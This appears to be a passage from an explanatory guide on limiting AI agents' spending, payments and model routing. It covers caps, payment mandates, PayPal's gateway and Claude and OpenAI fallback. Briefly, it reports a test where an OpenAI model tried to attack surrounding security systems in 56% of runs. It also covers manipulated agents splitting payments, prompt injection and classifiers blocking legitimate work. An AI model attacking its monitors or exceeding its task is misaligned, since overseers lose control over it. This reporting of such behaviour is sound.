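| Session | $5 per ticket | A loop within one ticket | The same fault in hundreds of tickets |
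| Person | $50 a day | One user's agents running in many sessions | Moderate overspending by many users |
| Team | $5,000 a month | The team's total exceeding its budget | One wasteful run that fits in the budget |

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends combining spending limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. Zaharia and colleagues suggest adding a daily cap per user to the cap per session, because otherwise a user can keep spending by opening new conversations.

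A session cap can be mistaken for a cap on total spending. On Anthropic's platform, a company can set a budget on a deployment, which is a configuration that starts sessions. The platform copies the budget to each session, so a deployment with a $20 budget that starts 100 sessions can spend $2,000.

When many people share a spending cap, one heavy user can exhaust the budget for everyone. Databricks lets customers block its Genie assistant when a group reaches its shared monthly threshold, but recommends sending only a warning at that point and blocking people only when they reach their individual limits.

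It can also be hard to tell which calls belong to the same run. According to Microsoft, gateways usually assign spending to an API key, the code a program uses to identify itself to the provider. A run may use several keys, and many runs may share a key. TokenOps instead attaches the same run ID to every call in a run, including calls by sub-agents in other programs. This works only if each program passes the ID on.

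### Limits on speed

Rate limits restrict how much an agent can use per minute or hour, rather than in total. They can also work by reservation. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS deducts the input tokens plus the maximum output from the customer's quota at the start of a request, adjusts the amount while the model writes, and returns the unused part at the end. Microsoft's documentation describes a similar reservation of output tokens for models on Databricks.

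A rate limit is a weak spending cap. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per minute, an agent could make two of the earlier 48,000-token calls every minute, which would cost up to $0.64 a minute, or about $920 a day. The limit still slows a runaway agent, which gives people more time to notice it. AWS's guidance recommends slowing agents down when overall usage is high and cutting off individual runaway sessions.

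Rate limits can also interrupt useful work. One Amazon endpoint has a separate quota for output, and AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* says that generation stops if this quota runs out partway through a response. The response is then returned with a notice that it is incomplete. The harness has to check for this notice, or the agent may continue with an incomplete answer.

### When the estimate or the bill is wrong

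Reservations are often much too large. In an AWS example, a Claude model's maximum output defaults to 64,000 tokens, so a request with 1,000 input tokens reserves 65,000 tokens of the customer's quota, even if the model then writes only 100. At the prices given earlier, a spending cap would set aside $1.28 for a call that costs $0.006, and an agent with a $1 budget could not make the call. Setting a realistic maximum for each kind of call prevents most of this, but a maximum that is too low cuts answers short.

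The input estimate can add to the problem. Khan's default estimator works from the text's length in bytes and applies a safety margin. Khan describes its reservations as four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls with very large reservations account for much of the excess. An estimator that adapts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the true cost but added about one to two seconds to each call.

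Reserving too much for a task matters most near the end of the budget. In one of Khan's tests, an agent had 40 small tasks and a $0.05 cap. It completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the program refused the other 18. The remaining $0.0096, about a fifth of the budget, would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but the program reserved roughly that much for a single task.

Reservations that are too small are more dangerous, because spending can then exceed the cap. Reasoning models write hidden text before they answer, and providers charge for it. Khan reports that this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the ordinary output limit does not always restrict it. A reservation based on that limit covers the hidden text only if the limit includes it. Khan recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning first and keeping the program's cap as a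 backup.

Settlement has a weakness of its own, since it relies on the provider to report how many tokens a call used. Khan points to four bug reports in one agent framework about missing or incorrect usage figures. If an application cancels a response while the model is still writing, the final figure may never arrive. To see how much this matters, Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a provider that reported only part of the true usage:

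| Share of true usage reported | Sessions over the cap | Average overspending |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| Half | 666 of 1,000 | 13.9% |
| One fifth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 137.9% |

The program cannot detect this from its own records, which look correct. Comparing those records with the provider's bill helps. When Khan's simulation did so after every three calls, average overspending in the worst row fell to 22.9%. In practice, a provider may not make billing data available that quickly.

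The prices used to enforce a cap can also differ from those on the bill. Anthropic measures session budgets at its public list prices, counting web searches and running time as well as tokens. A customer with a discount therefore reaches the cap before its real spending does, which is inconvenient but safe. If a provider raises its prices and the company's price table still contains the old ones, real spending can exceed the cap. Anthropic rejects a budgeted session if any model in it has no list price, because the platform could not measure the spending.

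### A catalogue of overruns

Khan's June 2026 paper also documents 63 confirmed overruns, in which agents overspent, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. Khan looked for popular agent projects on GitHub that offered a cost or token limit, or that had a public complaint about runaway spending, then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget," "infinite loop" and "runaway." The search produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110: the 63 overruns, 28 gaps that a project's maintainers had acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

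A second person independently sorted the entries into four classes, including fixed bugs, unfixed bugs and feature requests. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The count of 63 confirmed overruns comes from a different grouping, which Khan made separately. Khan warns that this count depends on where one draws the line between a bug and a feature request.

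Retry loops are the most common type of failure, with 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 involve costs that the software did not show properly, and 13 involve a context (the text the model has to read) that kept growing. In 12 cases the framework had no working budget feature, and in 11 an agent caused the problem by delegating to sub-agents. These categories are less reliable than the four classes. Agreement between the two raters was only 0.44 (kappa), partly because many cases fit more than one category, such as a retry loop that makes the context longer each time.

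The largest reported loss was about $2,150, all from one user. Another user spent $235 in four days because of a fault in Claude Code. One project reported a single call of up to two million tokens, made by a component meant to track the agent's activity. These sums are small for a company, so a team budget of $5,000 a month would not have stopped any of these cases by itself. A daily cap of $20 per person would have interrupted the Claude Code user on the first day if spending was spread evenly.

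The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for their budget problems and nobody knows how many agents ran without such problems. It also omits closed products and private incident reports. Khan also looked at 20 popular agent projects not chosen for budget problems and found relevant issues in 12. But only one person classified these issues, often from little more than a title and first comment, and a project with one complaint may have thousands of satisfied users. Khan found no case in which a control prevented an overrun before anyone paid for it, which is unsurprising because people rarely file bug reports about caps that worked.

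A cap would not have fixed most of the faults in the catalogue. The agent would still have looped or kept rereading the same text, but it would have spent less money. A cap also does not protect against destructive actions that cost little.

### PayPal's gateway

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, by Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues at PayPal (October 2026), describes budgets in a much larger setting, the company's own gateway for language models. As of September, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. The paper explains the design in detail but doesn't report how much money the budgets saved, how often they blocked people or how often users exceeded them.

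The gateway checks a person's budget before it forwards a request, but calculates the cost and records the spending only after the response. The paper doesn't describe reserving money for requests in progress. If several requests start while the person's spending is just below the limit, they could therefore all go through, as in the $10 example. A few extra calls make little difference to a monthly budget of hundreds of dollars, but the same design would be less suitable for a 50-cent cap on one task.

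The gateway stores spending separately for each person, model and period. A budget has no counter of its own. Whenever someone makes a request, the gateway adds up the relevant counters and divides by the limit:

share of budget used = spending on the covered models in the period ÷ limit

Suppose a developer has spent $180 this month on the most expensive models and $30 on others. Under a $300 budget for all models, the developer has used 210 ÷ 300, or 70%. If the company then adds a $150 limit for the expensive models, the developer has already used 180 ÷ 150, or 120%, of that limit. The new limit blocks those models immediately, even though the developer spent the money before it existed. The developer can still use the other models.

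Sasidharan and colleagues consider this one of their main lessons. Because the gateway keeps the most detailed totals, administrators can regroup models or add budgets without converting old data. They can also test a proposed rule on the current month's spending. But a badly chosen limit can stop many people as soon as it takes effect.

PayPal therefore introduces new controls in shadow mode, its equivalent of AWS's log-only mode. In this mode, users can already see how close they are to the limit. Once a rule is in force, it can, for example, send a warning at 90% of the limit and block access at 100%. It can also pause a person's access for a fixed time instead of blocking it until the period ends. Shadow mode shows whom a limit would affect, but not how people would change their behavior if it were enforced.

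A cap is ineffective if the people it restricts can freely raise it, so changes to it also need controls. PayPal's business units can propose limits for their own staff, within maximums set by the platform's administrators. Those administrators must approve each change unless they have allowed it to take effect automatically. Nobody can approve their own request. An approval can apply only to the exact version the administrator reviewed, so it does not cover later edits. The limits apply to each person in the unit, so hiring more people raises the unit's possible spending.

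PayPal's individual budgets cover developers and people who use AI through an internal platform. Applications with their own credentials fall under separate rules, which matters for agents that run without a user. For work on an internal platform, PayPal can also set a workflow budget, which caps total spending across all users of that workflow. The team is still extending the gateway to autonomous agents and their tool calls.

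The paper is unusually specific about what happens when part of the system breaks. A control fails closed if it refuses requests when it cannot complete its check, and it fails open if it lets them through:

| Failure | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that checks requests is down | Rejects the request |
| An access rule produces an error | Denies the request |
| A spending rule produces an error | Denies the request, or only logs the error in shadow mode |
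| The check for sensitive data cannot finish | Does not send the request |
| The configuration is invalid at startup | Refuses to start |
| New rules fail to load | Keeps the last working version |
| The service that collects metrics is down | Lets requests through |
| The user disconnects during a response | Still writes a usage record |

Failing closed protects the budget, but it makes all of the company's AI tools depend on the checking service. PayPal reports that the gateway has 99.999% availability and adds a median of 4 milliseconds to a request. The latency benchmark covered steps such as authentication and routing, but does not list budget checks.

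Keeping the last working version lets requests continue under tested rules, but if an administrator has just lowered a cap, the old limit stays in force until the new rules load. The control panel therefore shows both the version the administrator saved and the one the gateway is enforcing.

PayPal's first system sent usage records for interrupted responses through a queue in memory and silently lost some when the queue filled up or a user disconnected. The gateway therefore now writes them to its access log, which survives most such failures. Budgets still depend on the separate counters, which the gateway updates at the end of a response, so an interrupted call could appear in the log without its full cost counting toward the user's cap.

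## How is the money an agent pays to others limited?

An agent can cost very little to run and still move a lot of money. The shop's agent might spend 30 cents on model calls for a ticket and then refund $140. A cap on model spending applies only to the 30 cents, so refunds, purchases and transfers need their own limits.

Payment limits are in one respect easier to enforce than model budgets, because the amount is usually an argument of the tool call, so a policy can compare the exact figure with the limit before any money moves. But one payment too many can cost thousands of dollars, which the recipient may not return, whereas exceeding a model budget by one call typically costs a few cents.

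### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

The simplest control is a limit on each payment, such as the shop's rule that holds refunds above $100. An agent can get past this limit, intentionally or not, by splitting a payment. Two refunds of $70 give the customer $140, and neither is held. In general, n payments within a limit of L can total up to n × L. The shop could also limit the number of refunds, but a maximum of three would block a fourth refund even if it were only $5.

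A running total deals with splitting directly. The policy adds the proposed payment to the earlier ones in a given period and refuses it if the sum is too high. AWS documents such a rule in Dogwood. It forbids a transfer if the transfers of the last five minutes, including the proposed one, add up to 3,000 or more:

| Proposed transfer | Total including this transfer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | allow |
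| 1,000 | 2,000 | allow |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | deny |

The rule denies the third transfer because the total reaches 3,000, so the most an agent can move in five minutes is 2,999. A company that wants to allow exactly 3,000 has to write "more than" instead of "at least". A denied transfer does not count as a request, so the third one should not add to the total. A transfer of 500 would then bring the total to 2,500 and go through.

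A short window limits the rate of payments more than their total. Under this rule, an agent could send two transfers of 1,000 every five minutes, or about 576,000 a day. Another AWS example permits transfers only while the total for the past 24 hours stays below 60,000. A company could use both rules, one to slow a sudden burst and the other to limit the day's losses. It would have to enforce a monthly limit elsewhere, because 24 hours is the longest window AWS allows.

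The total includes only the amounts that the rule adds up. AWS's example adds up one field of one tool, so it would leave out store credit that the agent issued through a different tool. The field is also a number with no currency attached, so if the tool accepted several currencies, 1,000 yen would count as much as 1,000 dollars. The rule limits how much the agent pays but not whom it pays, so an attacker who persuaded the agent to send 1,000 twice would stay within the limit.

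### Payments still in progress

Parallel payments create the same race as parallel model calls, and the solution depends on which events the rule adds up. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, against a limit of $5,000. One version of the rule adds up the responses to completed transfers, and the other adds up requests:

| Transfer | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
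|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

The version that counts responses lets the agent send $6,000. The two rules differ by one word, so a reviewer could easily miss the mistake.

Counting responses can also fail when transfers come one at a time, because a proposed transfer has no response yet and the total leaves it out. After two completed transfers the total is $4,000, which is below the limit, so the rule allows a third. To prevent this, the rule's author would have to add the proposed amount separately.

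A smaller drawback of counting requests is that if the policy allows a transfer but the payment system rejects it, the request stays in the log and counts toward the limit until the window has passed. An agent whose $2,000 transfer fails twice could not try a third time, even though no money has moved. A model budget can avoid this by returning the reserved amount. For payments, it is usually better to err on the strict side.

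### What an account-wide limit needs

The running total and the limit on the number of transfers that AWS documents each cover only one session, so a caller can reset the total by supplying a new session ID. Even without any cheating, if the shop opens a session for each ticket, 100 tickets could lead to 100 separate totals of up to 2,999 each, or 299,900 altogether.

A limit on a whole account needs a single running total for that account, shared by all agents that pay from it. The total must carry over when a new session starts or the rules change, and an agent must not be able to choose which total its payment counts toward. The program must check and update the total in one step, as with a shared model budget.

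Every way an agent can pay also has to go through this check, which is hard to guarantee at a gateway. AWS temporal policies, for instance, can control a gateway and its targets only if they are all in the same account and region. The bank or payment processor is often a better place to limit spending, since it handles every payment from the account, whichever agent requested it. It can track the total spent while the gateway checks what the agent has read and done.

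### Limits that travel with the payment

The controls described so far assume that a company runs the agent and can put a program in front of it. But a consumer's shopping agent may buy from sellers that have never dealt with it. Several companies have therefore designed ways to attach the limit to the payment, so that the businesses handling it can check the limit. One is a payment mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may pay. Another is a scoped payment token, which replaces the card number and works only within set limits.

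Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and work on the standard is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes AP2's mandates. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses tokens, and *Delegate payment* sets out their limits. Visa offers a service called Visa Intelligent Commerce, and Mastercard has a system of signed records called Verifiable Intent.

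| Scheme | What the user approves | Amount, seller and expiry | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A final cart, or conditions for a later one | The final mandate fixes amount and seller; expiry is an optional field | The seller checks the goods; the wallet and, where involved, the card network check the payment |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A purchase at checkout | The token must have a maximum amount, a seller and an expiry | The payment provider that issues the token |
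| Visa | An instruction to the agent | Card credentials are for a specific amount and seller; an instruction can expire | Visa |
| Mastercard | Final details, or limits for a later purchase | Limits can cover all three | Sellers and card issuers can verify the signed record |

### When the user is present

In AP2, a user who is present sees the finished cart and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. They do this on a "trusted surface", an interface that must run ordinary code with no language model. The approval produces a checkout mandate, which goes to the seller and identifies the goods, and a payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the money. Both contain a hash of the seller's signed cart, a code calculated from its contents, so an attacker cannot reuse the payment mandate for a different cart.

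In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the buyer checks out in ChatGPT with a saved card. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the card details and an "allowance" to the seller's payment provider. The provider returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the seller to complete the order. The allowance must specify the maximum amount, currency, seller, checkout session and expiry time. If the maximum is $50, the seller cannot use the token to charge $60, and no other seller can use it.

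The two schemes use different evidence that the user agreed. The user can sign an AP2 mandate, although the specification also allows a trusted agent provider to sign. OpenAI signs the request for an Agentic Commerce Protocol token, but the request has no field for the buyer's signature. The payment provider can enforce the limits in the allowance but has to trust OpenAI that the buyer approved them.

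The user authenticates a purchase instruction with a passkey, a credential stored on their device. Visa checks that the agent's request for card credentials matches this instruction and, when the seller tries to charge the card, that the charge matches the agent's request. A company cannot create a purchase instruction for a user whose passkey setup failed unless Visa has approved an exception.

### When the user has left

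A user who will be absent cannot approve the final cart, so AP2 lets them sign an "open" mandate beforehand that sets conditions for the purchase. The mandate also names the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the mandate cannot use it. Once the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs a "closed" mandate with that key and presents both mandates.

AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase of one pair of sneakers. The user permits a payment of up to $200 to one seller within the next hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and signs the closed mandate 13 seconds later. The seller checks that the cart contains the permitted item, and the wallet checks the amount and the payee. A payment of $205 would fail. If the seller is unsure whether the cart meets the user's conditions, it can require the user to return and confirm.

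A mandate can include an amount range and a list of permitted sellers, but both are optional. A mandate that limits the amount but not the seller would still let a manipulated agent spend the full amount at the wrong seller. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also only recommends making the expiry as short as the task allows.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, makes the same distinction. The project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *verifiable-intent*, calls the two cases "immediate" and "autonomous" mode. In immediate mode, the user confirms the final details and the agent only forwards them. In autonomous mode, the user might ask for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop, and the agent chooses the products. According to a third-party summary by Legal Context Protocol, the user's authorization lasts about 15 minutes in immediate mode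 and between 24 hours and 30 days in autonomous mode. If that is right, a stolen or misused autonomous-mode authorization could remain valid for weeks.

Visa's developer guide has no such pair of modes, but its design seems to allow later purchases, because the user authenticates an instruction and the agent retrieves the card credentials afterward. One sample request in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* is for a list of school supplies costing less than $100 in total. Basis Theory is a company that connects agents to Visa's service. Its documentation, *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, lists a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry as parts of each instruction.

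The Agentic Commerce Protocol currently supports only one-time allowances, each for a particular checkout session. It has no equivalent of an open mandate, so a user cannot use the allowance to tell an agent to buy the sneakers whenever their price falls below $100.

### Splitting a purchase again

An amount range in a mandate is a limit on each payment, so the problem of splitting returns. AP2 has a separate budget condition for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly. It permits a payment if

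earlier payments under the mandate + proposed payment ≤ budget

If a signed mandate has a $1,000 budget, an agent that has made two $400 payments under it can spend up to $200 more. The companies that verify the mandate have to keep the running total, because the signed mandate doesn't change when the agent pays. Each budget covers only one mandate, so a user who signs five of these mandates has authorized up to $5,000. An account-wide limit has to be set separately.

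Mandates intended for a single purchase can also be misused. A manipulated agent could use the sneaker mandate for two carts of $199, and each would pass the $200 check. AP2 forbids the agent to present a second closed mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. The specification allows the wallet, card network and payment processor to reject overlapping mandates, but does not require them to. This is a weak point because the mandatory rule relies on the agent to obey it, while AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treat every agent as a potential attacker. The protection is much stronger if a payment company refuses the second use.

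The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in cents, but one example gives a maximum of "100.50", which looks like dollars. If a program wrote a $100 limit as 10,000 cents and the verifier read the figure as dollars, the limit would become $10,000. Companies that adopt the protocol should test that their software uses the same unit before relying on each other's checks.

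### Availability and liability

These schemes are at different stages of rollout. Visa's guide lists a production service, but companies need Visa's approval to use it. Mastercard said it would add Verifiable Intent to its Agent Pay service "in the coming months". Two payment processors, Adyen and Worldpay, document support for Agentic Commerce Protocol tokens. Worldpay supports the tokens only for guest card payments and does not offer 3-D Secure with them, in which the cardholder's bank can ask for extra confirmation.

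The documents only partly settle who pays when something goes wrong. OpenAI states that it is not the merchant of record, the business formally responsible for the sale, and that refunds and chargebacks remain with the seller and its payment provider. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves dispute handling to others. Mastercard likewise describes Verifiable Intent as an audit trail. If an agent buys the wrong $199 sneakers under a valid $200 mandate, the signatures can show that the payment was within the user's limits, but not who should bear the loss.

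## When is the choice of model a control?

Spending caps and payment limits determine whether a step goes ahead. A policy can also let the work continue with a different model. This is model routing, the use of rules to choose which model handles a request. Companies use it to save money, to keep certain people or data away from certain models, and to make risky requests less dangerous.

Changing the model reduces danger only when the danger comes from the model's abilities. A weaker model may not help much with building malware. But it could still refund $140 to the wrong customer, because that takes no special ability and the shop's agent keeps its access to the payment system when its model changes.

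### Routing to save money

Many requests are easy enough for a small, cheap model. A router predicts each request's difficulty and picks a model before any model answers. A cascade sends every request to the small model first, checks the answer, and passes the request to a large model if the answer looks poor. FrugalGPT and RouteLLM are early systems that route queries to trade cost against quality. Sasidharan and colleagues see this work as a complement to a gateway like PayPal's, which can enforce the budget.

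In a cascade, the average cost of a request is

expected cost = small model's price + share passed on × large model's price

Suppose the small model costs $0.02 per request and the large one $0.20, and the cascade escalates 30% of requests to the large model. The average cost is then $0.02 + 0.30 × $0.20 = $0.08, compared with $0.20 if the large model handled everything. A router that sent the same 30% directly to the large model would average $0.074 plus the cost of the prediction, because it would avoid the small model's failed attempts. However, the router has to predict from the request alone which model is needed, while the cascade can evaluate the small model's actual answer.

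These figures are averages. Each request the cascade passes on costs $0.22, and if it passes on more than 90% of requests, using the large model for everything would be cheaper. A company that wants a firm limit still needs a spending cap.

The savings can also hide a loss of quality. Suppose the small model gets 25 of 100 requests wrong. If the check catches 20 of these and also rejects 10 good answers, the cascade sends 30 requests to the larger model and lets five wrong answers through. A stricter check would catch more mistakes but send more requests to the larger model. If it sent 50%, the average cost would rise to $0.12.

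A 5% error rate may be acceptable for a chatbot, but an agent builds each step on the previous ones. If each step had an independent 5% chance of an undetected mistake, only 36% of 20-step tasks would have none. That is probably too pessimistic where the agent can notice and repair mistakes, but some steps cannot be undone. A cascade for the refund agent would have to check the small model's tool call before the harness runs it, because the large model cannot take back a refund.

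Switching models in the middle of a task has a cost because the new model has to process the whole history again. Providers usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed and cached, which suits agents because they resend the same history with every call. PayPal's gateway marks the stable parts of a coding agent's input for caching. Suppose the large model charges $4 per million input tokens but only $0.40 for cached text, and the small model charges $1. If the large model has cached 40,000 tokens of history, sending them again would cost $0.016, while sending them to the small model would cost $0.04. A router that chooses a model at every step can therefore spend more by switching to the one with the lower list price.

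Sending an agent's requests to another vendor's model can also break the agent's tool use. Google's Gemini attaches a signature to each tool call and requires the agent program to return it on the next turn, but some programs drop fields they don't recognize. PayPal's gateway avoids this problem by encoding the signature in the tool call's ID, which the program has to return anyway.

Users may distrust a router whose choices they cannot see. When OpenAI introduced automatic routing with GPT-5 in 2025, some users found it opaque and unreliable, according to The Decoder, and some suspected that it steered costly requests toward cheaper models. OpenAI then let users choose between modes and raised the limits on its reasoning model.

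### Lists of permitted models

A permission rule is easier to enforce, because software only has to compare the requested model with a list. PayPal's gateway applies several lists in turn. The platform's administrators decide which models are available and which parts of the company may use each one. They can also limit a new model to a named group until a set date. A business unit's administrators can then switch a model off for their own staff. Except for pilot programs, each list can only narrow what the previous ones allow. Some rules name a leader and apply to everyone below that person in the reporting chain, so they keep working when teams move.

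These lists are hard to bypass because users and their agents never hold the vendors' credentials. The gateway obtains them itself after checking the lists. It also replies "not found" for both forbidden and nonexistent models, so an agent cannot discover hidden models by trying names.

Model companies also use permissions to control access to models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is open only to selected organizations. OpenAI has a similar program for security work. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval covers a particular person or service, project, model and product, and can affect which model an alias leads to. An agent's model could therefore change even if the name in its configuration stays the same.

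A rule about who may use a model can only be as precise as the company's knowledge of its users. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

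Permission can also depend on the data, as in the shop's rule for tickets with medical details. PayPal runs some models inside its own network, but its data-protection layer changes or blocks the text. Depending on the use case, the layer can reject a request that contains personal data, mask the data, or replace it with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the response. Masking keeps the choice of model open but can spoil the task. For example, a model cannot apply an age limit if the date of birth is hidden. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that detection is probabilistic, so some sensitive data may still reach an outside model. A rule based on where the data came from would avoid that uncertainty if someone has labeled the source correctly.

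### When a budget forces the switch

Omnigent's hard cap forces the agent onto a cheaper model when money runs short. Easy tasks rarely reach the cap, so the weaker model is most likely to take over on difficult ones. ChatGPT had a similar rule in 2025, based on message count instead of cost. After 3,000 messages in a week to GPT-5's reasoning model, it moved users to a smaller version.

Zaharia and colleagues do not report any test of whether an agent remains as safe after such a switch. It may not, since the earlier tests of prompts showed that some models break the same written rules far more often than others.

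Two models from one company can also differ widely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from a hacking exercise and set up decoys to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the figures don't describe normal use. They do suggest that moving an agent from the newer model to the older one could make it less likely to stay within its task.

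By contrast, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deception, similar to that of the older Opus 4.8, and it expects the same of Fable 5. A substitute model is therefore not necessarily less safe, and the effect of switching has to be measured for each pair. Both companies tested their own models, and neither result measures resistance to prompt injection, which matters a great deal for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

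*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, provides some evidence on reliability. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5's figure excludes tasks that its safeguards diverted.

Rules enforced in software still apply when the model changes, but instructions in the prompt may not have the same effect on the new model. A company should therefore test a cheaper substitute on the agent's own tasks, including some with planted instructions, before approving it. It could also tighten the software rules when it switches models, for instance by holding every refund.

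### How OpenAI has rerouted risky requests

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that conversations on sensitive and emotional topics might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with care. The router decided message by message, and each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had first presented the idea as a safeguard for "acute distress", and Turley's statement extended it to a much wider range of conversations.

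Paying users objected that they had chosen one model and received another. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be free to pick the model that suits them. Turley explained what the router was for and that its effect was temporary. This did not fully answer the complaint, because a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask about it.

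OpenAI used a similar method for cybersecurity when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), there was no definitive evidence that the model had reached OpenAI's "High" level of cyber capability, but the company could not rule it out and took precautions. As one precaution, described in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and warned that legitimate work might also be rerouted. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

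*Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, reports that on February 12 Codex had become slower and felt different. The logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering, but at first only the newest test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice of the change. The post does not establish the cause, but it shows how an unannounced change of model can look to a user.

OpenAI's later documents describe other responses. With GPT-5.6, some requests about cybersecurity or biology went through an additional check. While waiting, users could choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI said the check would never switch models without telling them. Repeated flags could temporarily extend the check to every request from an account. A later version of OpenAI's page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes only the check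 and a possible block.

OpenAI added a monitor for Astra that checks for the model's own unauthorized actions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action. If the task is running through the API, it stops. The API can also return an error or suspend access when OpenAI's systems detect possible cyber misuse. These responses interrupt more work than rerouting does, but users can be sure which model did the work.

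Legitimate work can also trigger these systems. In an example from OpenAI, the default version of GPT-5.5 flagged a request to reproduce a published vulnerability, even though the purpose was to confirm a fix in an authorized environment.

### What Claude's fallback does

On recent Claude models, "fallback" means that a less capable model handles a request that the chosen model's safeguards have blocked. In Anthropic's apps, it works as follows:

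1. Classifiers check each request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations.
2. If a classifier blocks the request, the app runs it again on a less capable model in the same conversation.
3. The app shows a notice and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on the substitute until the user switches back.

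Switching back to the original model may not help, because the blocked text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The substitute model also has its own safeguards and may refuse the same request.

The substitute depends on the model and the subject. The table follows Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, as they stood in September 2026:

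| Chosen model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Some work on building frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

"Dual-use" biology covers subjects such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, without any fallback.

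Anthropic chose fallback because it considers an answer from Opus 4.8 much better for the user than a refusal. Fallback is meant to withhold only the abilities that the stronger model adds. When researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same ones. Fallback doesn't prevent work that the substitute can do, unless the substitute's own safeguards block it.

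If the check covers everything the model reads, a customer's attachment that discusses viruses might move the agent to the substitute model for the rest of the session, even though nobody asked about biology. Routers in general are also open to manipulation, since an attacker may be able to disguise a request that should cause a switch or plant text that causes a needless one.

Fallback can also complicate a spending cap. If a classifier stops a response midway, Anthropic charges for the input and the partial output, then for the substitute model's response at that model's rates. It gives a credit for the cached text that the substitute cannot reuse. A program that reserves money before each call would need to reserve enough for both models.

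### How often Claude falls back

At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Outside evaluators found very different rates, depending on the work:

| Test of Fable 5 | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions |
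| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

A biology company could not have planned around the 5% average. These figures come from before August, when Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards.

Benchmark scores "with fallback" combine answers from two models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and at 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 contributed about 38 of the 93 points. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scoring methods differed by only 0.22 points. The score with fallback is a reasonable guide to what users of Anthropic's apps receive, but it is a poor measure of Fable 5's own ability in subjects that its safeguards block.

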